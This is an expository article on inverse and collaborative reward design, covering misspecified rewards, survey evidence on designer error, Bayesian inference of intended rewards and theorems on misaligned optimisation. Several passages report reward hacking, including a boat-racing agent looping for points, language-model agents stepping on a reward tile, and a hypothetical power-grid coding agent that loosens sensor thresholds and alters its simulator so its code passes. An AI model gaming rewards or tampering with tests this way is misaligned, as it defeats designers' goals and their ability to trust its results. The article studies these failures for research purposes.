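# Collaborative Reward Design: Learning from a Designer Who Can Be Wrong

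## What a reward function is and how designers get it wrong

Collaborative reward design is an approach to giving AI systems their goals. A person, the designer, writes a reward function, which is a rule that turns what the system does into a number for the system to maximise. The system treats that rule as evidence of what the designer wants, stays uncertain about the rest, and asks her questions or shows her cases where the rule goes wrong. "Collaborative reward design" is a descriptive label, and the papers use the terms inverse, active, independent or assisted reward design. Most of the founding papers date from 2017 to 2021, and all the papers assume that the designer means well but makes mistakes.

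### Rewards, features and regret

Suppose a household robot has to carry coffee from the kitchen to a desk. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, models such a task as a Markov decision process. The process has a set of states (where the robot stands, whether it holds the cup), a set of actions (one step in some direction), the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function. It also has either a limit on the number of steps or a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Everything except the reward function is called the environment. A policy specifies the action for each state, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that results when the robot follows the policy. The optimal policy has the highest expected total reward.

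Most of the work on collaborative reward design uses linear rewards. The designer picks some measurable quantities, the features, and gives each a weight. In the notation of Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, a trajectory ξ earns

r(ξ; w) = w · φ(ξ),

where φ(ξ) lists how much of each feature the trajectory contains and w lists the weights. Suppose the designer of the coffee robot wants to charge 1 point for every step and 3 more for every step on the carpet, because coffee stains. The direct route takes 6 steps, 4 of them on carpet, and scores −6 − 12 = −18. The detour over the tiles takes 12 steps and scores −12, so the robot should take the detour.

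Now suppose she writes 1 for the carpet where she should have written 3. Under this stated reward, the direct route scores −10 and the detour still scores −12, so the robot walks across the carpet. Under the intended reward, which captures what she wants, the direct route scores −18 and the detour −12. The difference of 6 is the regret. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses the same comparison to define misspecification. A stated reward is misspecified in an environment if the policy that is optimal for it earns less intended reward there than the best policy would. Whether a reward is misspecified therefore depends on the environment. In a flat without carpet, the two rewards produce identical behaviour, and a designer who tests her robot only there will never find the error.

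A robot that does not know the right carpet penalty can keep several candidates and use Bayes' rule to revise their probabilities as evidence arrives. It multiplies each candidate's probability by how likely the new evidence would be if that candidate were right, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The revised probabilities are called the posterior. Suppose penalties of 1 and 3 start at 50% each, and the designer steers the robot off the carpet. Assume she would do this 90% of the time if the right penalty were 3, and 20% of the time if it were 1. The products are 0.45 and 0.10, so the probability of 3 rises to about 82%. The 90% and 20% are assumptions about how people behave, and if they are inaccurate, the posterior will be too.

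### When the agent is limited and when the designer is

A stated reward can differ from the intended one on purpose. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated the score by which one judges an agent's whole life, which they called fitness, from the reward the agent learns from. For a given agent, the optimal reward is the one that yields the highest expected fitness over a distribution of environments:

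r* = argmax over r of E[F(h)],

where h is the history of the agent learning with reward r in a sampled environment, and F is the fitness function.

Their test used a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent gained a point of fitness for every time step on which it was not hungry. It could not eat while thirsty, and after drinking it became thirsty again with probability 0.1 per step. Drinking earned no fitness. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best one differed from the fitness function. It gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty but only −0.01 for being hungry and not thirsty, which was enough to make the agent drink in good time. Every reward that beat the best purely fitness-based one penalised thirst, though only a narrow range of penalties worked. Some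 rewards favoured not being thirsty so strongly that the agent was rarely thirsty but still had low fitness.

The agent is the limited party here, since it has one lifetime of 75,000 steps to learn in and benefits from a hint. Sorg, Singh and Lewis make the general point in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* that when agents are limited in their ability to achieve their goals, a designer can gain by giving them goals that differ from her own.

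Hadfield-Menell and colleagues kept Singh and colleagues' formal problem but treated the designer, rather than the agent, as limited. Their reward design problem has four parts: the intended reward, the environment the designer has in mind, the set of reward functions she could write, and a model of how the agent behaves under each of them. She has to choose the reward function whose resulting behaviour scores best on the intended reward. Singh and colleagues treat the gap between the stated and intended rewards as part of a good solution, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat it as the designer's error, because she solves the problem only approximately. They therefore infer the intended reward from the stated one, a method called inverse reward design.

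The two kinds of gap look the same in a written reward function. If it includes a bonus for drinking water, a reader cannot tell whether the designer cares about water or added the bonus to help a slow learner.

### Write, train, watch, edit

Designers usually write a reward, train a policy on it, watch what the policy does, then edit the reward and repeat. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a benchmark study from October 2026, notes that the field jokingly calls this "graduate student descent". Along the way, designers add reward shaping, which is extra reward for behaviour that tends to lead to success. Some forms of shaping provably leave the optimal policy unchanged, but improvised shaping may change it.

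*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 19 published papers on reinforcement learning for driving, 10 of them closely. At least 13 of the 19 used reward shaping, which adds terms to guide learning, such as a bonus for staying near the middle of the lane or a penalty for changing lanes. The lane-change penalty counts against a car that moves over to give a pedestrian room. Eight of the 13 were among the papers studied closely, and none of the eight stated which part of its reward defined the goal and which part was shaping.

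Knox and colleagues then compared a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it stays parked. They could estimate both totals for nine of the ten rewards, and in seven of the nine the crash scored higher. For example, a reward might give 1 point for every 10 metres of progress and deduct 50 for a collision. On a two-kilometre trip, a car that crashes halfway would get 100 − 50 = 50 points, while a parked car would get 0. Raising the deduction to 300 puts the two trips in the right order, but a car that crashes halfway through every second trip then averages zero (200 points for a success, −200 for a crash), the same as a car that stays parked.

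Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even crash rate for all nine rewards. Every rate was at least as high as their rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17, and the rate for the strictest reward was 2,000 times as high. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where the comparison is unfair. Designers might set the collision penalty low because a realistic one would teach a beginner never to drive. Knox and colleagues reply that training can start from a competent policy, or raise the penalty in steps until it reaches its true value, as long as that value is recorded.

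The designers in eight of the papers told Knox and colleagues that they had written a linear reward and then adjusted its weights or features by hand until the car drove acceptably. That probably explains why the survey found no spectacular failures, since the designers would have seen and fixed them. The flaws that remain are those the tests did not reveal. Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning (2024)* still found that driving research put too little emphasis on reward design.

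For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners, 92% of whom had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. They then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, an hour to design a reward function for the hungry-thirsty grid. Each participant had to choose a reward value for each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst, as well as a learning algorithm and its settings. The reward function had to work wherever the food and water were.

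25 of the 30 submitted rewards had the right optimal behaviour when food and water were in adjacent corners, but 14 did when they were in opposite corners. So 53% of the participants failed to specify a task with four parameters, and many of the failed rewards worked in the easy layouts but not in the hard ones.

The transcripts suggest that many participants overlooked how rewards add up over time. Most (83%) ranked the four situations from best to worst and assigned numbers to match, and only 30% mentioned accumulation. One participant gave −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry and not thirsty, −0.35 for thirsty and not hungry, and 1 for neither. Each number looks reasonable by itself, but the optimal policy is to stand at the water and drink for ever, because a learning algorithm maximises the total reward and 0.3 per step adds up.

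Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had also discarded a reward that did much better under at least one of three standard algorithms. One discarded a reward that scored 138,092 with a common algorithm and submitted one that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, meaning that the designer has tuned the reward to the particular learner she is using.

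The task was simple, and participants had only an hour. But 97% of them shaped their rewards, even though any of the available algorithms could have learned from a plain reward of 1 for not being hungry and 0 otherwise. Designers are unlikely to do better with twenty features and no agreed measure of success.

### Omissions, bad trade-offs and features that come apart

The hardest error to fix by tuning is an omitted consideration. In the running example of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an engineer called Alice builds a robot that should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She expects only grass and dirt, so her reward covers only those. The robot later encounters lava. Its terrain classifier was never trained on lava and returns a meaningless label, so the reward based on that label is arbitrary and the robot may drive straight in. No choice of weights for grass and dirt would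 have helped. Driving rewards can have less obvious omissions of the same kind. For example, a reward that counts progress but leaves out passenger comfort doesn't penalize hard braking or jerky steering.

In a wrong trade-off, the reward includes everything relevant but weights it incorrectly, as with the carpet penalty of 1 or the collision penalties in the driving papers. A designer can catch this in training if some training environment forces the agent to choose between the competing goals. The adjacent-corner layouts in the hungry-thirsty study did not force this choice.

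The third kind of error does not show up in training. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give their robot two sensors that both recognise the target. As long as the sensors agree, it makes no difference which one the reward relies on, so Alice has no reason to think about it. In deployment, the robot finds cells that one sensor reads as target and the other as grass. The stated reward happens to rely on the sensor that reads "target", so the robot goes to those cells.

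Features can also come apart without any change of scene, because the optimisation itself pulls them apart. Average speed is a fair measure of traffic flow until, in an example from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, the controlled cars learn to keep it high by blocking the on-ramps. Researchers call this reward hacking: scoring well on the stated reward in a way that defeats its purpose. (Knox and colleagues dislike the term, which blames the agent for correctly optimising a flawed function.)

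The standard historical case is a boat-racing agent that Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described in 2016. They had trained it on the video game CoastRunners, which awards points for hitting targets along the course. According to *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020), the agent learned to hit these targets instead of moving forward to the finish, because that earned more reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that it looped in place to do so. Someone playing to win earns points while progressing along the course, so points must have looked like a safe proxy for progress. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trace many such cases to designers who misjudge how small rewards accumulate, which is the mistake Booth and colleagues recorded in their transcripts.

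Newer systems still have this problem. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned a set of small safety test worlds from 2017 into text and ran four language models through them, none of them a leading model when the paper appeared in June 2026. In one world, a miniature boat race, GPT-5-mini ended up stepping on and off a single reward tile. It averaged 12.66 on the hidden score for real progress, where about 45 is the maximum, while a Qwen reasoning model completed laps and scored 48.42. The prompts did not state the goal, so part of the shortfall may be confusion. Telling a weaker Qwen model to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96, still less than half of what the reasoning model scored without that instruction. Further training smaller models on the visible reward widened the gap between their visible and hidden scores.

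Rewards that experts wrote for public benchmarks have the same weakness. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward on simulated humanoid walking and crawling, but two of the study's authors rated the motions and judged all nine unnatural. Two raters is very few, but the authors also wrote simple scripts that hop backwards or rock in place, and these earned about as much reward. In another benchmark, a simulated care robot passed the same 75% mark for scratching a patient's itch while at one point pressing on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

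## The argument that a stated reward is evidence, not a definition

A designer's tests cover only some of the environments her robot will meet. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore argue that the robot should read her stated reward as an observation about what she wants, made in a particular context, and not as a definition of it. Their argument has four premises:

1. The designer wants something, the intended reward, and wrote the stated reward to serve it.
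2. She chose this stated reward because it produces good behaviour in the environments she considered.
3. Many different intended rewards would make that same behaviour good in those environments.
4. In other environments, these rewards favour different behaviour.

The stated reward is therefore evidence for all of these candidates, and the system should not be certain of the one she wrote down.

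Suppose Alice, the engineer whose robot met lava, writes a reward that subtracts 1 point for each step and 3 more for each step on grass. Her training map has a direct route of 6 steps, 4 of them on grass, and a dirt path of 12 steps. The robot takes the dirt path, and Alice is satisfied. If she did not mind grass at all, she would have wanted the direct route (−6 rather than −12) and would probably have written a different reward, so the reward she wrote is evidence that she does mind. But it is not evidence about lava, because the training map has none. The dirt path would score −12 whether the reward subtracted 50 points for each step on lava or nothing.

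In deployment, the robot can cross a lava field in 5 steps, 2 of them on lava, or go round it in 9. Crossing scores −5 if lava is harmless and −105 if each step on lava loses an extra 50 points, while the detour scores −9 either way. Once the robot believes there is more than a 4% chance that lava is harmful, the detour is better on average, even though the reward Alice wrote favours crossing.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that rewards which agree in training should count as equally likely. Strictly, Alice's choice leaves their relative odds unchanged. The argument gives the robot a reason to doubt that lava is harmless, but any reason to think it is dangerous has to come from somewhere else. The robot also has to know which environments Alice had in mind. If she had pictured lava and judged it harmless, a robot that knows only her training map would doubt her needlessly.

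### Why did she choose these words?

People make the same kind of inference about language. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all of them are, although the sentence is also true if they all are. The philosopher Paul Grice explained that listeners draw such conclusions because they assume the speaker chose her words sensibly and would have said "all" if she had meant it.

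Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method to models of language that apply Bayes' rule at two levels. At the lower level, a literal listener knows only what the words mean. When he hears that "some" apples are red, he gives "all are red" and "only some are red" 50% each. A speaker who knows that all the apples are red can say "all", which would make him certain, or "some", which would leave him at 50%. If she picks each word in proportion to the probability he would then give to the truth, she says "all" two thirds of the time and "some" one third. A speaker who knows that only some are red always says "some". A second listener, who reasons about how the speaker picks her words, therefore gives "only some are red" a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + ⅓), or 75%, when he hears "some".

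The designer corresponds to the speaker, and a robot that optimises whatever reward she writes corresponds to the literal listener. The robot that corresponds to the second listener infers her intentions by considering why she chose this reward over the others she could have written.

The lack of a lava penalty in Alice's reward is evidence that she doesn't mind the robot crossing lava only if a penalty would have made a difference in training. On a map without lava, a penalty changes nothing, so the robot can't learn anything from its absence. If the training map had contained lava, and Alice had watched the robot cross it and kept her reward, the missing penalty would be good evidence that she did not mind.

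### What "well-meaning but not perfect" means

In the model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the designer tries to write down a fixed intended reward but sometimes gets it wrong. She is more likely to write a reward that would produce better behaviour in the environments she has in mind. The coffee robot's designer, for example, might write the correct carpet penalty, 3, in 95% of cases and write 1 in the other 5%.

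An accuracy parameter, β, determines how often the designer makes mistakes. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that, in this family of models, raising β from zero to infinity takes a person from random choice to perfect choice. With infinite β, the designer would always write a reward that works perfectly on her training map, but she could still leave out lava. Reading her reward literally would be justified only if it were right in every environment.

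A random source (β = 0) would write 1 and 3 equally often, and the robot would learn nothing from either. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give the example of a neural network that scores outcomes before anyone has trained it on human feedback. They call such a reward uninformed because it carries no information about what the designer wants or about the world.

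The method assumes that the designer means well, and the robot cannot confirm this from the stated reward. A manipulative person might write a carpet penalty of 300 to push the robot's estimate up, or write 1 because she wants the carpet ruined. Her choice still conveys information, but a robot that takes her for a well-meaning designer would misread it and draw confident, false conclusions.

A person may also not yet know what she wants. In *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) studies a robot that helps someone choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, like a row of slot machines. Her early instructions reflect what she has tried so far, so they are poor evidence of what will turn out best for her. The pair can still learn as fast as possible if she uses her instructions only to signal what she has seen. But if the robot decodes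 them using a different scheme from hers, the results can be arbitrarily bad.

The definition also excludes consistent mistakes. A designer who always underestimates how small rewards add up, as many of Booth and colleagues' participants did, will favour certain bad rewards over better ones, but under the model, designers choose better rewards more often.

### Is there an intended reward to find?

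The argument assumes that an intended reward lies behind the stated one. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, denies this for many of the values people care about most. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Spizzirri holds that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. The designer of a content moderation system, for example, has to balance free expression, user safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy. If she hesitates over the weights, it is because "there is no right weighting to know". On this view, a system that tries to infer those weights is estimating something that does not exist.

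Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a secure one without political freedom. Someone may prefer neither and yet not find them equally good. If the two options were exactly equal, a slightly higher income abroad would make moving preferable, but many people would still prefer neither. Assigning each option a single number cannot represent this pattern, since two equal numbers stop being equal as soon as one of them rises. They cite experiments that found such gaps in people's preferences, and conclude that utility functions are at best approximations of what people prefer.

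If a system asks the designer to choose between two outcomes and she answers arbitrarily because she has no preference, half her answers will go each way. Under the standard model, this is evidence that the outcomes are equally good, so any small advantage then decides between them. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) makes a related objection, that data on what people choose cannot reliably reveal which of their values are incommensurable.

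Preferences also leave out the reasoning about values that produced them. According to *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), this makes it hard for models based on preferences to tell real progress from arbitrary change. Suppose a designer raises her carpet penalty after a month. She may be correcting a mistake or may have changed her mind, but a model with a fixed intended reward can only treat the change as a correction.

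One reply is that the intended reward can be a useful modelling device wherever people are willing to trade their values off against each other, even if it is not a fact about anyone's mind. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant this for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people know roughly how much time they would give up for comfort. Fetching coffee without staining the carpet is such a task. For broader systems, they propose alignment with the standards of a social role, such as that of a good assistant. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* objects that those standards can be incommensurable too.

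Another reply is to keep the values separate and give the system several scores instead of one. Spizzirri answers that the system must still choose a single action. It can apply a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask a person each time, and asking every time does not scale. A system that asks only when its candidate rewards disagree asks less often but still needs someone who can answer.

Spizzirri's objection is also limited to specifications that have stopped updating, and Spizzirri accepts that fixed ones are often adequate for bounded tools under outside supervision. A system that keeps revising its estimate of the intended reward escapes part of this criticism. Spizzirri still counts assistance games, in which a machine learns a reward that only the person knows, among the approaches caught in the trap, because they assume that the person's values form a utility function. The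 linear methods have the same weakness, since their weights can change but their list of features and assumption of one right answer usually cannot.

### Rewards as incomplete contracts

The intended reward also need not lie entirely in the designer's head. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract. A complete contract would specify what the parties owe each other in every possible circumstance, and real contracts almost never do. An agreement to deliver peas next Tuesday has no clause for a hurricane that destroys the crop. People leave such gaps because they cannot foresee everything, drafting takes effort, or no court could verify the missing term.

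Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match each of these reasons to one in reward design. Designers overlook circumstances, save engineering effort, and want things that nobody knows how to turn into a reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore regard misspecified rewards as routine and largely unavoidable, though better engineering would remove some errors.

Some gaps in contracts are deliberate. The parties may plan to renegotiate when they know more, much as designers plan to revise a reward. A school may pay teachers a fixed salary because a bonus for test scores would draw effort away from creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. Similarly, a designer might leave a measurable goal out of a reward to protect one she can't measure. So a missing term doesn't prove that she forgot it or doesn't care about it.

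Law and custom fill many of the gaps in human contracts. Suppose someone pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and a vase stands in her way. The contract does not mention vases, but she walks around the vase anyway. She knows others would blame her for breaking it, and she might have to pay for it or lose the job. Lawyers call such unwritten obligations implied terms.

A fixed rule about vases could not replace this knowledge. If the boxes hold medical equipment for injured patients, nobody cares about the vase, unless the patients believe that breaking it would anger the gods and slow their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want machines that can predict what a community would condemn in a given context, and they distinguish this from learning one person's preferences.

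Norms of this kind could give the robot a reason to think that lava is bad, which Alice's stated reward cannot. In Bayesian terms, norms would shape the probabilities the robot starts with, and the robot would then revise them using her stated reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield present this as a conjecture and a research programme, without a working system. Norms cannot help where a community has none, or where two communities disagree.

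### Do errors cost more as optimisation improves?

Hadfield-Menell gives two reasons to expect that misspecified rewards will do more harm as AI improves. People will use more capable systems where more is at stake, and those systems will be better at exploiting any gap between the stated and the intended reward. Theorems can support only the second reason, and only under their assumptions.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a world with several attributes that a person values. The stated reward includes only some of these attributes, but all of them draw on a shared resource. In the paper's example of a content feed, the attributes are advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The intended reward is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100.

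Suppose the feed starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, for a total of 16, and no attribute can fall below zero. The designers reward only revenue and engagement. As the system shifts resources towards them, the total may first rise to at most 20, which it reaches if all four attributes are at 5. But the stated reward can still increase, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero. The total is then 14.1, which is lower than at the start. The environment stayed the same throughout, so the loss came only from further optimisation.

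Their first theorem generalises the final step. If the stated reward is continuous and rises with every attribute it mentions, and the world settles into a stable state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. Their main theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. It assumes:

- The intended reward and the use of resources are continuous and rise with every attribute.
- The stated reward stays fixed, omits at least one attribute, and rises with those it mentions.
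- The system eventually pushes the stated reward as high as it can go.

If an omitted attribute can fall far enough, the system will eventually reduce the intended reward to any given level, however low, though the reward may not stay there. This holds for every such incomplete reward if and only if the possible states above any given level of intended reward form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Strongly diminishing returns on every attribute, together with some regularity conditions, are enough to guarantee this.

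These assumptions limit the theorem. In the feed example, the floor at zero keeps the loss to 1.9 points. The model does not cover an omitted concern that uses none of the shared resource, or a system that stops early.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the person replace the stated reward at regular intervals. If the system may behave in any way between updates, she can guarantee nothing better than switching it off at once, because it might wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain. They therefore assume an efficient system, one that reduces omitted attributes only to serve the stated reward. They also assume that the intended reward is smooth and has no increasing returns, and that resource use is smooth and does not rise more slowly as attributes grow. If the stated reward then covers the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resource, and values them correctly, sufficiently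 small changes are sure to be improvements. A person who updates the stated reward often enough, relative to the system's speed, can produce a series of these improvements.

This supports revising rewards as the system goes along, but doing so is hard for the designer. She must know at each step which attributes matter most, and the problem began because she could not list them all.

Marklund and colleagues ask instead how much information a safe reward would need to contain. They imagine a coding agent that maintains a power grid's software and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered by sensors, so the agent loosens the sensor thresholds and then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Designers could fix this flaw once they saw it, but they could not list every flaw in advance. An incompetent agent that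 acted at random would probably never get its code accepted.

Their first theorem puts a lower bound on the information that the stated reward r̂ must carry about the intended reward r*:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1 / p) · D(V ‖ u).

I is measured in bits. V is the lowest average intended reward that counts as safe. The number u is slightly above the average intended reward that a capable system would earn by optimising the best uninformed reward. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much a coin that lands heads with probability V differs from one that lands heads with probability u. The number p is the highest chance that a capable system has of bringing about any one particular outcome it aims for. If p is small, the designer has to identify many safe outcomes, because any one of them may be unattainable.

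The bound depends heavily on these numbers. With V = 0.5 and u = 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the reward needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is not prohibitive. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger figures. They guess, without measurements, that describing a single safe outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes and that a designer might need millions or billions of alternatives.

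The theorem assumes that the designer fixes the reward before the system learns about its environment, and that the reward depends only on outcomes. The system then knows the environment and finds the best policy for the stated reward. What the designer wants must also be independent of what is attainable, and her intended rewards for different outcomes must be independent draws from the same distribution. This last assumption is very strong, because it implies that the system can't use how bad a blackout would be in one town to infer anything about a blackout in the next. By contrast, if the reward is linear in the right features, a few weights determine the value of every outcome.

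Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and their second theorem relaxes it by sorting outcomes into groups that share the same intended reward. Different groups remain independent. The bound keeps its form, but p becomes the chance of reaching any outcome in a group. They argue that grouping need not shrink the bound much, since similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. If they aren't, large groups are easier to reach and the bound shrinks.

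A third theorem concerns weaker optimisation. It assumes that there are finitely many policies and outcomes, and that the policies which look best without any information do not always perform equally well. Then, for any limit above zero on how much information a stated reward carries, there is a reward within that limit that leads to better results than those policies if the system optimises it gently enough. The theorem does not show that a designer would find such a reward.

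None of the three theorems covers a system that keeps learning what the designer wants. Marklund and colleagues write that fixing the reward in advance is clearly not optimal, and they suggest the system could ask the designer about outcomes it is unsure of. They leave open when asking would be enough to avoid a catastrophe.

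## Inferring the intended reward from the stated one

Alice's robot has reason to trust her reward about grass and to doubt it about lava. To act on this, it needs a probability for each reward she might have intended, given the one she stated. This is the problem of inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues solve with Bayes' rule. The robot starts with:

- the rewards the designer might intend, each with a starting probability
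- the training environment
- the rewards she could have stated
- a model of how a robot would behave in training under each of those
- the reward she did state

The result is a posterior over intended rewards. An older method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a person's reward from demonstrations of her behaviour. In inverse reward design, the robot observes a written reward function instead.

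### How likely is she to write this reward?

Bayes' rule requires the probability that the designer would state one reward while intending another. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w* · φ̃),

where w* holds the intended weights, w̃ holds the stated weights, and φ̃ is the average amount of each feature in the behaviour that w̃ produces in training. To work this out, the robot plans in the training environment with the stated reward, counts the features of the resulting behaviour and scores those counts with the intended weights. It then multiplies the score by the accuracy parameter β and takes the exponential. With β = 1, the designer is about 2.7 times as likely to state a reward if the behaviour it produces is one point better.

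Suppose a reward gives a number of points for each step on dirt, grass and lava, in that order, and there are three candidates:

- A = (−1, −2, 0)
- B = (−1, −2, −5)
- C = (−1, −1, 0)

They are equally likely at first, they are also the only rewards the designer can state, and β is 1. Her training map offers a route of 3 dirt steps and a route of 2 grass steps. Under A and B, the dirt route scores −3 and the grass route −4, so a robot given either reward takes the dirt. Under C, the grass route scores −2 and the dirt route −3, so the robot takes the grass. (In the original model, the robot sometimes takes the worse route. Here it always takes the better one.)

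If the designer intends A, stating A or B leads to the dirt route, worth −3, and stating C leads to the grass route, worth −4. The exponentials are 0.0498, 0.0498 and 0.0183. Dividing each by their total gives 42%, 42% and 16%. The same calculation for the other two intended rewards completes the table.

| Intended reward | States A | States B | States C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42% | 42% | 16% |
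| B | 42% | 42% | 16% |
| C | 21% | 21% | 58% |

She states A. The column for A contains 42%, 42% and 21%, and rescaling these to add up to one gives a posterior of about 0.40 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.20 for C. The robot has learned that she probably minds grass more than dirt, but nothing about lava, so B is as likely as A even though she stated A.

A higher β would make the robot more confident about grass. With β = 3, the probability of C falls to about 4%, which is too low if the designer is less reliable than β = 3 implies. But A and B remain equally probable at any β.

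The columns for A and B are identical, so the posterior would have been the same if she had stated B. Even if she had thought of lava and deliberately written a penalty of 5 points, the penalty would have given the robot no information, because the model assumes that she judges rewards only by the behaviour they produce in training. To communicate the penalty, she would have to put lava on the training map. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Hadfield-Menell acknowledged that the model leaves out the important fact that people tend to choose their test environments to communicate what they care about.

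The model also assumes that the designer writes her reward for a robot that will take it literally. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, pointed out that if she knew the robot would reinterpret her reward, she might do better to write a different one. Hadfield-Menell agreed, but said the model was meant for cases where people don't think that far ahead. He thought a designer who does would do best to add the missing situations to her training environment.

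### Counting the rewards she did not write

Written out in full, the posterior is

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w),

where P(w) is the starting probability of the candidate w. The normalising constant Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w · φ) over all the rewards the designer could have stated, with φ taken from the behaviour that each one produces. In the example, it is the total used to turn each row of the table into percentages: 0.118 for A and B, and 0.235 for C.

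Without this division, the three candidates would tie, since all of them give the dirt route −3. C becomes less likely because a designer who intended C would probably have stated it to get the grass route, which is worth −2 under C. The division also keeps the robot from favouring candidates that give higher rewards overall. Otherwise, adding 100 points to every route would make a candidate look far more likely, although the resulting behaviour would be the same.

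The sum Z(w) is easy to compute with three possible rewards. A real designer can choose from infinitely many, and each one adds a term that requires solving a planning problem. Bayesian methods can often avoid computing the total that makes the posterior add up to one, because it cancels when two candidates are compared. Z(w) doesn't cancel, because it is different for each candidate. Statisticians call such problems doubly intractable. One reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at first confused the two totals, and raised the paper's score after the authors explained the difference.

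Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One is to draw a limited number of rewards at random, find the behaviour each produces in training, and add up only those terms. The robot can reuse these behaviours for every candidate. It also helped to include the best behaviour for the candidate being evaluated, and the example suggests why. If the random draw contained A and B but not C, the sum would omit the better option available to a designer who intended C, and all three candidates would tie at one third. Adding each candidate's own best behaviour brings the posterior to 0.38, 0.38 and 0.24, close to the exact answer.

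The other approximation adds up trajectories instead of rewards:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · [exp(w · φ̃) / Σ exp(w · φ(ξ))]^β,

where the sum runs over every trajectory ξ the robot could follow in training. This is the formula that a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning would use after watching β demonstrations with average features φ̃. In effect, the robot works out what the stated reward would make it do in training, then pretends the designer has shown it that behaviour β times. The more it trusts her, the more demonstrations it imagines.

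In the example, the approximation gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. C's probability is slightly lower than in the exact calculation because the approximation counts the dirt route once, whereas the exact sum counts it twice, for A and for B. The approximation works this well because, in this model, a stated reward only conveys which behaviour is good in training.

### Planning for the worst case

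In deployment, the robot must choose between one step across lava and three steps around it on dirt. The detour scores −3 under every candidate. Crossing scores 0 under A and C and −5 under B, for an average of −2, so a robot that maximizes the average score crosses the lava.

Because the rewards are linear, planning for the average reward is the same as planning with a single reward made of the average weights, here (−1, −1.8, −2), so the robot's uncertainty about each weight doesn't affect its plan. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that such a robot would behave much like one that follows the stated reward. Terrain the designer never considered keeps the average value it had before she wrote anything, and as far as the robot knows, lava might help it reach the gold.

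Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use risk-averse planning. The robot draws a set of candidate rewards from its posterior and chooses the trajectory with the best worst case:

ξ* = argmax over ξ of min over w of w · φ(ξ).

In the example, crossing has a worst case of −5 and the detour −3, so the robot goes round.

The probability of B does not matter here as long as B is among the rewards drawn, so 1% would have the same effect as 40%. But if none of the rewards subtracted more than 3 points for lava, the robot would have no reason to take the detour. Its caution comes from the range of rewards it considered possible at the start. A reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked how to choose those starting probabilities, and it gives no general answer. In the AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell said they had used a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution out of laziness.

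The robot can look for the worst case over a whole trajectory or separately at each step. Suppose a shortcut crosses one cell of lava and one of ice, and a detour loses 7 points. One sampled reward subtracts 5 points for lava only, and the other subtracts 5 for ice only. Over the whole trajectory, the shortcut loses 5 points under either reward, so the robot takes it. If the robot instead assumes the worst at each step, it counts 5 for the lava and 5 for the ice, for a total of 10, and takes the detour.

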